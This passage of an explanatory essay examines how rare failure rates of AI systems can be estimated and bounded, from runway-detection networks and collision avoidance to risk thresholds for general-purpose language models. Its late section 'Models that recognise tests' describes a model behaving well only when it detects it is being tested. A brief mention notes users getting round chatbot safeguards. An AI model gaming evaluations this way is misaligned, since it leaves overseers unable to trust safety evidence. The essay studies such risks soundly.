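Runway detectors face similar changes. For *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, using three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on new X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four sources. Another detector, trained only on approaches within stated limits of angle and distance, found a little over half of the runways just outside those limits. The images show only good weather so far, but the researchers plan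 to add clouds, night and changing seasons.

Exchangeability can also fail within one data set, because images of the same runway resemble one another. Ducoffe and colleagues took a few hundred pictures per training runway, partly because thousands would have been too similar. For a guarantee that holds at a new airport, developers would have to treat each airport as one example and score it by its worst image. The lowest error rate they could then guarantee with the 260 airports of LARD 2.0 would be 1 in 261, regardless of the number of images per airport. For landings at familiar airports, the natural example is again a whole landing.

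Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the loss. For independent examples it amounts to

P(the set misses the truth) ≤ a + 2d,

where d is the average distance between the conditions behind each calibration example and those behind the new one. The distance between two sets of conditions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Suppose that one landing in a thousand involves a kind of scene that the calibration data lack. Then d is at least 0.001, and the formula allows an error rate of 0.2 per cent even if the developers set a to 10⁻⁹. The actual loss may be smaller, because a new scene does no harm if the network's errors on it are no worse than before. If the scene always fools the network, however, the error rate is about one in a thousand, a million times the target. Barber and colleagues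 note that, because the loss adds to a, it matters most when a is extremely low.

In their experiments, coverage fell short even at ordinary error rates. Prediction sets intended to cover 90 per cent of outcomes covered 85.2 per cent on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. When the team shuffled the same data, which makes them exchangeable, coverage rose to 89.9 per cent. In a simulated election forecast that used American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the rest, coverage was 74.3 per cent.

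### Methods that adjust to change

Barber and colleagues reduce the loss of coverage by giving more weight to calibration examples that are recent or similar to the new one, which raised coverage on the electricity data to about 89 per cent. But discounting old examples makes the sample limit stricter. In the electricity experiment, each example counted 1 per cent less than the next more recent one, so the weights add up to at most 99, however long the record. With these weights, the method cannot give an informative set at an error rate below one in a hundred.

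Another approach corrects the threshold in use. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès adjust the working error rate after every prediction:

new rate = old rate + γ × (a − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set excluded the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step, 0.005 in their experiments. With a at 10 per cent, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The long-run share of misses approaches a, whatever happens to the data. On stock prices, the method kept its coverage near 90 per cent through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed.

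The guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate, and the first miss may destroy the aircraft. To guarantee an average within 10⁻⁹ of the target, the method needs about 2 × 10¹¹ predictions. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making 1,200 landings a year with 600 images per landing, would need about 280 years to make that many. With a target miss rate of 10⁻⁹, a single miss would push the working rate below zero, and the prediction sets would then contain every possible answer for the next billion predictions.

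The method also needs the true answer after each prediction, and a correction made after the flight comes too late for that landing. Changing the threshold in service might count as learning during operation, which EASA does not currently allow.

### A margin as a warning

Conformal prediction is more useful for deciding when to withhold an output. Suppose a system can tolerate a position error of five metres, and it shows guidance only when every position in the prediction set is within five metres of its estimate. An undetected error of more than five metres can then happen only if the set excludes the true position, which has a probability of at most a. The other large errors become announced losses of guidance. Daedalean's hazard assessment for guidance shown to a pilot classed unannounced wrong guidance as major and announced loss as minor, so withholding guidance reduces the severity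 of these errors. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) demonstrates a related monitor that uses conformal prediction to warn test pilots in advance.

For this to work, the margin has to grow when the image is hard. The fixed margins that Zouzou and colleagues tested are the same for a clear runway and a hazy one, so a monitor could not use them to identify hard images. Angelopoulos and Bates describe margins that are a multiple of the network's uncertainty estimate, which varies between images. Under distribution shift, though, the network's output may be wrong while its uncertainty estimate is low, and then the margin stays small.

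The pilot also needs to know how often the displayed guidance is wrong, which a does not measure. If a is 1 per cent and the system withholds guidance on nine landings in ten, the position could be wrong on up to a tenth of the landings where guidance is shown.

Aviation already uses a comparable scheme for satellite navigation, and Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) adapt it to runway images in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. Their system calculates a protection level, a limit on the position error that should hold even if one measurement has an undetected fault. If the protection level exceeds the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system declares itself unavailable. It detects faults as a satellite receiver does, by comparing the measurements. The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation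 have six unknowns, which leaves two redundant measurements for the check. The check misses faults that shift the corners in a mutually consistent way. The researchers therefore have to list the possible faults, assign a probability to each, and divide the tolerable risk among them.

They object that conformal sets for position and orientation include no such list or division of risk. This is a fair criticism, but the fault probabilities in their own method need evidence too. Their method also assumes that ordinary errors follow a bell curve, and Daedalean's errors departed from that curve mostly at the extremes. These assumptions let the method reach very small probabilities with little data. Conformal prediction does not make these assumptions and cannot go below the limit set by the sample size.

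If developers score whole landings, they can use that limit to tell which severity classes the method can support. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft makes 1.2 million landings a year.

| Failure condition | Tolerable rate | Landings needed for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | One day |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Three months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 25 years |
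| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 2,500 years |

Conformal prediction can easily support the failure-probability target for minor conditions, and a large operator may be able to use it for major ones. Both depend on future landings resembling the recorded ones and on margins narrow enough for the system to show its guidance most of the time. A single gross error among the 300,000 landings would widen the margins considerably. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, conformal prediction can support only part of a design, together with equipment that fails for different reasons.

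More varied data would help more than a larger number of similar images. *Reaching the Tail* (2026), a forecasting study outside aviation, kept the calibration set at 254 examples and changed only how many came from months with rare events. Increasing that number from 0 to 16 raised coverage for current values from 81.5 to 89.2 per cent, but made no difference to forecasts one and three months ahead. For a runway system, images of hazy approaches to unfamiliar airports would probably help more than additional images of clear approaches to the same runway.

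Aircraft that still land by other means could collect such data safely by running the network without using its output and later comparing its estimates with a satellite or radio position. The reference position would have to be very accurate, because any error in it would appear in the score as the network's error. Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database of runway corners was typically wrong by a few metres. If one landing in a thousand has patches of snow beside the runway, the fleet would record about 1,200 such landings in a year, enough to calibrate separately for snow at an error rate of about one in a thousand.

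## Whether rare failures can be estimated without seeing them

Held-out tests, generalization bounds and conformal prediction all need more landings as the target failure rate falls, and billions of them at 10⁻⁹. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that plain simulation also needs about 10¹¹ runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 10 per cent. In the right conditions, other methods work with only thousands of runs, but they require engineers to know how likely each input is or to assume how the rarest errors behave. For a camera above a runway, either can be wrong by far more than 10⁻⁹.

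### Making failures common

Importance sampling changes the simulation so that failures happen often, then corrects for the change. Suppose a landing network fails only when haze, low sun and snow beside the runway occur together, and each occurs independently on one landing in a thousand. The failure probability is 10⁻⁹. An engineer makes each condition occur on half of the simulated landings, so about one in eight fails, and gives each failure a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated one:

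(0.001 / 0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹.

If 125 of 1,000 simulated landings fail, the estimate is 125 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of about 8 per cent.

That 8 per cent covers only random sampling error. If haze makes low sun and snow each ten times more likely, the true probability is 10⁻⁷, not 10⁻⁹. The estimate is also wrong if the network has another weakness. Suppose the network also fails on an unrelated scene, which the engineer left at its natural frequency of one in ten million landings. A thousand simulated landings will almost certainly not include that scene, so the estimate will stay at 10⁻⁹ when the true probability is a hundred times higher. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check on such a calculation, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, can give a good result even when the simulation has missed important ways of failing.

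They tested the method on language models, mostly by estimating the chance that a model produces a particular word or word fragment in a short text. They trained a copy of the model to produce that word or fragment often, sampled from the copy and reweighted the results. For 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the reference value, after training that used another 38,400 texts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of harmful answers, matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples at probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

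These results show that engineers can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ without 10¹¹ runs. But the importance weights are exact because a language model can compute the exact probability of every text it might write, and nobody has the exact probability of a runway scene.

### Approaching failure in steps

Splitting methods break a rare failure into a chain of common events. For example, the distance from a runway's centreline to its edge could be divided by nine lines, the last at the edge itself. If an aircraft has a one in ten chance of drifting from the centreline to the first line, and the same chance of drifting from each line to the next, the probability of leaving the runway is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹. The program simulates 1,000 landings, keeps those that reach the first line, copies them, continues the copies with new random disturbances, and repeats this at each line. With 1,000 runs per step,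 or 9,000 in all, the standard error is at best about 28 per cent of the estimate.

The method needs failures that develop gradually. An aircraft that drifts crosses every line on the way to failure, but a network that suddenly locks on to a parallel taxiway may give no intermediate sign, which leaves the program nothing to copy. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the steps with a learned measure of closeness to failure, and derives an upper limit on the estimate that holds with high probability even if the simulation stops early. Such a limit can account for an unlucky sample, but not for a simulator with the wrong frequencies. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) finds the most likely path to a failure, but does not give the failure's total probability.

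### The simulated encounters behind ACAS X

Aviation already uses simulation to estimate the risk of one rare event, a mid-air collision. Large airliners worldwide must carry TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor is the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu for drones. The designers of ACAS X optimised it against a cost function, at first to improve safety and reduce alerts (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*). Kuchar (2005) writes in *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems* that the evaluation the international community considers necessary to certify such systems centres on a statistically valid estimate of their performance.

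Engineers first need a model of how aircraft meet. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) extracted encounters from radar data and fitted a Bayesian network to them, which models the probabilities of features such as changes in climb and turn rates during an encounter. Analysts then draw new encounters from the model and simulate each one with different equipment and pilot responses. They count the near-collisions and compute a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested version 7.1 of one such system, TCAS, on 500,000 of these simulated encounters. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that analysts can also use importance sampling, in which they draw more of the encounters that are likely to end badly and reweight the results.

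The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, written for EASA, compares a version of ACAS X for airliners with TCAS 7.1 on encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. That is ten times the three billion hours that the zero-failure rule requires for 10⁻⁹. The analysts could cover so many hours because they simulated only the close encounters. If an aircraft has one close encounter every 10,000 hours, thirty billion hours contain only three million encounters.

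However, the encounter model behind the simulation is based on about 12 million hours of European radar data, so there are some 2,500 simulated hours for each recorded hour. A kind of encounter that happens once in 12 million hours has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in the data. If it always ended in a near-collision, it alone would contribute about 8 × 10⁻⁸ near-collisions per hour, some 80 times the catastrophic target. The model can combine recorded features in new ways, which covers some unrecorded encounters, but only to the extent that its assumptions about which features occur together are correct.

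Inaccuracies in the model matter less for ACAS X than they would for a runway network, because the European study compares two systems. If the model contains twice as many dangerous encounters as the real sky, the near-collision rates of both systems roughly double and their ranking is likely to stay the same. The same error would directly affect a claim of 10⁻⁹ for a single system. ACAS X also takes as input only a few physical quantities that radar can measure, whereas a simulator for a camera network has to generate whole images. The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained on one flight simulator did poorly on images from other sources.

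### Extending the tail

Extreme-value methods don't need a simulator. They measure how close each test case came to failure and extrapolate from the worst cases to rarer ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this to harmful chatbot answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measured p, the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and converted it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to higher scores.

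For example, suppose the test gives the first three rows of this table. The score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity, and extending that trend in a straight line gives the last two rows.

| Share of queries | Score they exceed | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −3 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1% |
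| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1 | 7% |

Even if none of the answers to 1,000 test queries is harmful, evaluators can use the results to predict that 100,000 queries will probably include one with a 7 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst query. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by at most one order, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

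The tests never went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale, and the evaluation and deployment queries always came from the same source. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes a further limit, that such methods use only the few observations in the tail. A line fitted to ten scores is based on only ten data points, whether the test had a hundred queries or a thousand.

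*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. The paper also shows that the forecast can be far too low when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kinds. It proposes training the model until its worst cases follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about three on prompts marked as toxic. This training needs scores from a set as large as the deployment it is meant to predict, so a manufacturer would still need the billion landings.

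A runway network could have the same problem. Suppose that in a million recorded landings the position error exceeds 2 metres once in 10,000 landings, 2.5 metres once in 100,000 and 3 metres once in a million. Extrapolating this trend gives an error of 4.5 metres at one in a billion, which is inside a five-metre limit. But suppose also that one landing in ten million has a strip of snow that shifts the estimate by 20 metres. The million recorded landings have a 90 per cent chance of including no such landing, and the true failure rate is a hundred times the one-in-a-billion target.

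### Estimating from the network's internal values

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, is looking for estimates that do not depend on finding a failing input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular word fragment as the likeliest next one when given random text of a specified kind. Wu and Hilton picked fragments with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running the model 4.3 billion times for each kind of text. Each method could use 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find these events reliably.

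Two of the four methods use importance sampling, and the other two extrapolate from the model's internal values. The better extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the internal values from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If an output needs both parts to be unusual, each about once in 30,000 runs, the method can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ without having observed the output. Engineers make a similar calculation when they multiply the failure rates of two pumps, and both calculations rely on the two parts being independent.

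Both importance-sampling methods did better than this one. All four methods beat plain sampling, although the fourth, which fits a bell curve, barely did. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, and a developer facing a real rare failure would have no known probabilities to fit the formula to.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because none of the sampled inputs produced them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated, especially for the rarest outputs, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of splitting applied to the model's internal values, gave estimates that were centred closer to the truth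 but varied more. The best method depended on the penalty for underestimating, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave the best results when that penalty was high. A safety assessor would probably make the same choice. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest outputs, since at 10⁻⁹ they rest on about four observed events. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

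Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, used no samples. Their method describes the inputs by their average, spread and some finer statistics, and calculates how each layer of the network changes these. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs of the network, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30 per cent. The networks had random weights and the inputs followed a normal distribution. Extending the method to trained networks, or to inputs known only from examples, is an open problem. Applying it to a network trained on runway photographs would require both extensions.

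### The comparison with pumps and relays

Supporters of these methods can reply that aviation has never observed a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in its hardware either. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the measured failure rates of ordinary parts in a fault tree. If regulators accept that calculation, it seems unfair to reject a weighted simulation for also resting on assumptions.

The reply is right about the arithmetic, but the assumptions behind the two calculations differ in how well anyone can check them.

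| What the calculation needs | Two hydraulic pumps | A camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the basic events | Service records of identical pumps | Weather and light records, for conditions that somebody has named |
| List of causes | Long experience and the inspection of failed parts | Any scene that might appear, with no list to check against |
| Independence | Engineers can trace shared fluid, power and wiring | Errors may share a cause that no drawing shows |

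Regulators also rely less on the hardware figure than the reply suggests, since a calculation alone is generally not enough for a catastrophic condition. The FAA does not let a manufacturer use a probability to exclude a single failure, and a manufacturer would be trying to do that if it gave an estimate of 10⁻⁹ for one network that steers an aircraft alone. The comparison with hardware is fairer when a failure requires a few measurable events to coincide, as in the fast-intruder encounters that a proof about ACAS Xu might leave uncovered.

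### What record would justify relying on them

Developers could earn trust in a method by checking its forecasts against what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this for chatbots in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave a new model old conversations to continue, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in its replies, and fixed their forecasts before looking at how often each kind occurred in real use. Most forecasts for this and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst was 21 times too low, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better where rates had changed substantially.

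Williams and colleagues also traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. For a camera network, this suggests checking how well the simulator matches reality before checking whether its mix of weather is right.

An airline could run a landing network without using its output, to test the manufacturer's published forecasts of how often the position error will exceed two metres, three metres and so on. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft makes about 1.2 million landings a year, so an error forecast at 10⁻⁵ per landing should occur about 12 times in a year, and one forecast at 10⁻⁶ about 12 times in ten years. These tests could expose a bad method, but the last three orders of magnitude, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, would still be extrapolated.

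The number of successful forecasts needed depends on how badly a forecast can miss. Suppose a method forecasts a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but for one forecast in a hundred the true rate is 10⁻⁶ because of a scene that nobody included. The average true rate is then about 10⁻⁸, ten times the target. To keep the average near 2 × 10⁻⁹, within the FAA's factor of three, no more than one forecast in a thousand could miss so badly. By the zero-failure rule, showing that would take about 3,000 independent forecasts without such a miss, and no manufacturer is likely to certify that many different networks.

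The requirement is much easier to meet for major failure conditions. If at most one in ten forecasts of 10⁻⁵ is too low, and none is too low by more than tenfold, the average failure rate is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the FAA's tolerance for a remote condition. About 30 successful forecasts on different networks would support the one-in-ten limit, and the fleet could check each new forecast within about three months.

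## Whether such targets can be set for general-purpose AI models

A runway network does one job, and an engineer can say what counts as failure. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can write software, explain chemistry and operate a computer, often for millions of people. Forecasts of rare chatbot answers estimate how often such a model produces a dangerous output. Several researchers want to go further and limit the probability of the resulting harm, citing aviation as a precedent.

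### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a threshold might be that releasing a model must not raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

Regulators and developers already use two easier substitutes for such targets. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used in training. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it. Developers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk, but the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

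Koessler and colleagues would therefore use the risk threshold to set the capability threshold. If a regulator accepts an increase of one in 10,000 in the yearly probability of a biological attack, and ten groups would attempt one with a model's help, the model may raise each group's yearly chance of success by about one in 100,000. Evaluators would then look for the level of capability that produces this increase. The calculation requires the number of groups, which intelligence agencies may be able to estimate, and the model's effect on their chances, which its developer knows best.

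Other industries offer little guidance on what number to choose. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The limit also depends on how many scenarios it covers. US rocket-launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

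### Severity levels for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It grades harm in six levels, and the table gives the lower end of each.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
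| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

(The $40 billion should probably be $400 billion, since the neighbouring levels all work out to $10 million per death.) The loss of an aircraft, the worst outcome on the aviation scale, reaches only the second level here. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a similar scale, on which "catastrophic" starts above a million deaths.

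Assessors then estimate how likely each scenario is within a set period, such as one or five years, by splitting it into steps:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it).

Multiplying probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.001 gives five in a million. Each probability is conditional on the one before, so the multiplication does not require independence, but each one needs evidence. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

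Wisakanto and colleagues place the result in one of several probability bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, to avoid false precision. The bands run down to one in 100 million and the next band starts at one in a trillion, so aviation's one in a billion falls in a gap. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The levels roughly follow expected deaths, so a one in ten chance of 20 deaths and a one in a million chance of 3.5 million deaths both score 5.

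The report card shows the highest level among the scenarios and does not add up their probabilities. This keeps the worst scenario visible, but a hundred separate scenarios with a probability of one in 100,000 each would look no worse than one of them, even though their combined probability is about one in a thousand. An aviation failure budget is meant to limit that sum. Wisakanto and colleagues also let the decision-maker choose the acceptable level, so their scale has no equivalent of aviation's rule that a catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable.

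### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to prove a bound on the probability of harm. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, including how often a harm may occur. Ideally society would set these limits by collective deliberation.
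3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The closed-loop proofs about ACAS Xu use the equations of flight as the world model and a minimum distance between aircraft as the specification. To prove similarly that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice.

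The probability that the world model is wrong also limits the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, the proved property holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a million steps and an ε of one in a million, that is only 37 per cent. Reaching 99.9 per cent would require demonstrating an ε of one in a billion for a model of human society.

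Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must itself predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. Even if that is true, people might not be able to inspect such a model or measure its error rate. Their better argument is that every safety claim rests on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down.

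### What the rules and the companies' policies contain

The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Act requires measures against that risk to take its severity and probability into account, but gives no number for this requirement. The code of practice is meant to spell out these developers' duties. Its third draft, from 2025, asked them to analyse systemic risks, determine whether the risks were acceptable and report on each model.

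At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all chosen capabilities in the policies they published by June. OpenAI called its limits risk thresholds but did not specify a probability or an amount of harm. The nearest thing to a risk threshold was Google's promise to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, which Koessler and colleagues considered very vague. Anthropic planned to take likelihood into account later. In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues still saw no quantified assessments in the field that were proportionate to the possible harm.

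### What the aviation scheme takes for granted

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour depends on several facts about aircraft, and most of them do not hold for a general-purpose model.

The British authority could divide its total among a hundred catastrophic conditions because an aircraft has a limited set of functions, and engineers can go through them one by one. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so they sample hazards using a catalogue of capabilities, kinds of knowledge, means of access and areas of impact. Sampling can turn up scenarios nobody had considered, but it can't show that none remain. If a regulator allowed a total of one in 10,000 per year and gave a tenth of it to each of ten known scenarios, nothing would be left for unknown ones.

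The FAA uses "failure" to mean that something no longer works as intended. A model that gives a terrorist correct instructions has not failed in this sense. Wisakanto and colleagues call this a competence-based hazard and expect such hazards to cause larger harms than errors do. A safety analysis that covers only wrong outputs would miss these hazards.

Failure-probability targets in aviation apply to a fixed design. A certificate covers one aircraft type, and anyone who modifies the aircraft must at least reassess the effect on its safety analysis. An AI developer can also freeze a version of a model, so general-purpose models partly meet this condition. However, customers retrain models for their own purposes and connect them to new tools, and the developer frequently replaces versions. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to state whether an assessment covers a single build or a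 whole product line with its future versions. To assess a product line, they would have to estimate the risk of models that do not exist yet.

Aviation sets its failure-probability targets per flight hour. Airlines count those hours, and a failure condition arises on a particular flight. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit per year, as nuclear regulators use, but note that a terrorist might take several years to develop a weapon with a model's help. A yearly limit also allows less risk per use as the number of users grows. If people send a model a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years allows one for every 3.65 × 10¹⁵ requests. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the model meets this limit would require about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, even if the model and its users never changed.

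Harm can also occur anywhere in the world, and much of the risk, such as the risk of cyberattacks, would exist without the model. Koessler and colleagues would therefore limit the increase in risk that a model causes. The increase depends on the baseline, and it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each company could argue that its own model adds little risk because the others are just as dangerous.

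Dalrymple and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rates of separate models that screen the same input for attacks, provided the models fail independently. The experiments on shared wrong answers showed that language models often don't. If many hospitals or banks run copies of one model, a single flaw could also affect all of them. Some safeguards are independent of the model, such as a laboratory that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but the developer does not control them and cannot assure their reliability.

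Aviation's failure-probability targets assume no deliberate attack, but attackers are central to the risk from a general-purpose model. The FAA's circular lets analysts include external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of the term "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The frequency of gusts does not depend on an aircraft's weak points, whereas attackers look for a model's weak points and repeat whatever works. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. A low failure rate on random requests is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate on requests chosen to cause a failure.

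EASA's guidance does not yet cover general-purpose AI models. Its 2024 Concept Paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers only machine learning, including deep neural networks, and leaves generative AI built on large language models to later issues. This exclusion does not rule out certifying such models, but an applicant who proposed one would have no agreed objectives to meet. EASA also reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants towards systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge.

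### Models that recognise tests

All the statistical methods in the earlier sections assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in service under the same conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a model could violate this assumption by detecting features that occur only in tests and behaving well when it finds them.

Suppose a new model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor, but its outputs mention more often that it is being tested. The new model could be behaving better everywhere, or only in situations that look like tests.

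Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises the tests. If a model recognises 99 per cent of its tests and never misbehaves in those, a developer who runs 300,000 tests without a failure would claim a failure rate below one in 100,000. But only 3,000 of the tests would be informative, and they support a rate below one in a thousand. The developer cannot easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

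The problem is smaller where tests closely resemble ordinary use, as in OpenAI's forecasts, which are based on continuations of real conversations. Realistic tests are harder to make for the events a catastrophic class would contain, such as an attack on a power grid.

### The case for a number that nobody can demonstrate

A company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it states a figure. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Such a limit also puts different dangers on one scale. If a company's capability thresholds tolerate a yearly risk of one in 100 for cyberattacks and one in 100,000 for equally deadly biological attacks, comparing the two shows where the next safety measure would do the most good. The comparison can be useful even if both estimates are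 off by a factor of ten.

However, a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and nobody can check the estimate against experience. An assessor who writes "one in a million" for an event without precedent may be doing little more than guessing, but the figure looks like a measured failure rate, such as that of a pump. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about separate stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that none of them controls the result. This helps against deliberate manipulation, but small errors in the same direction multiply. If each of five experts puts the probability of one stage at half its true value, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

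Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible, and close to how the FAA treats its own probability targets, which never replace the ban on single failures. A developer could use a risk threshold to decide which dangers to work on first or when to notify its board or a regulator, but not to claim that a model is safe because its estimated risk falls below the threshold.

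Aviation also has a precedent for regulating safety equipment without a probability target. The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability requirements because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to determine their probability. Instead, it requires design features or specific reliability tests for this equipment. Capability thresholds are similar in that they tie required safeguards to something evaluators can measure. But developers can't test whether their safeguards will stop a determined attacker as directly as the FAA can test whether a slide inflates.
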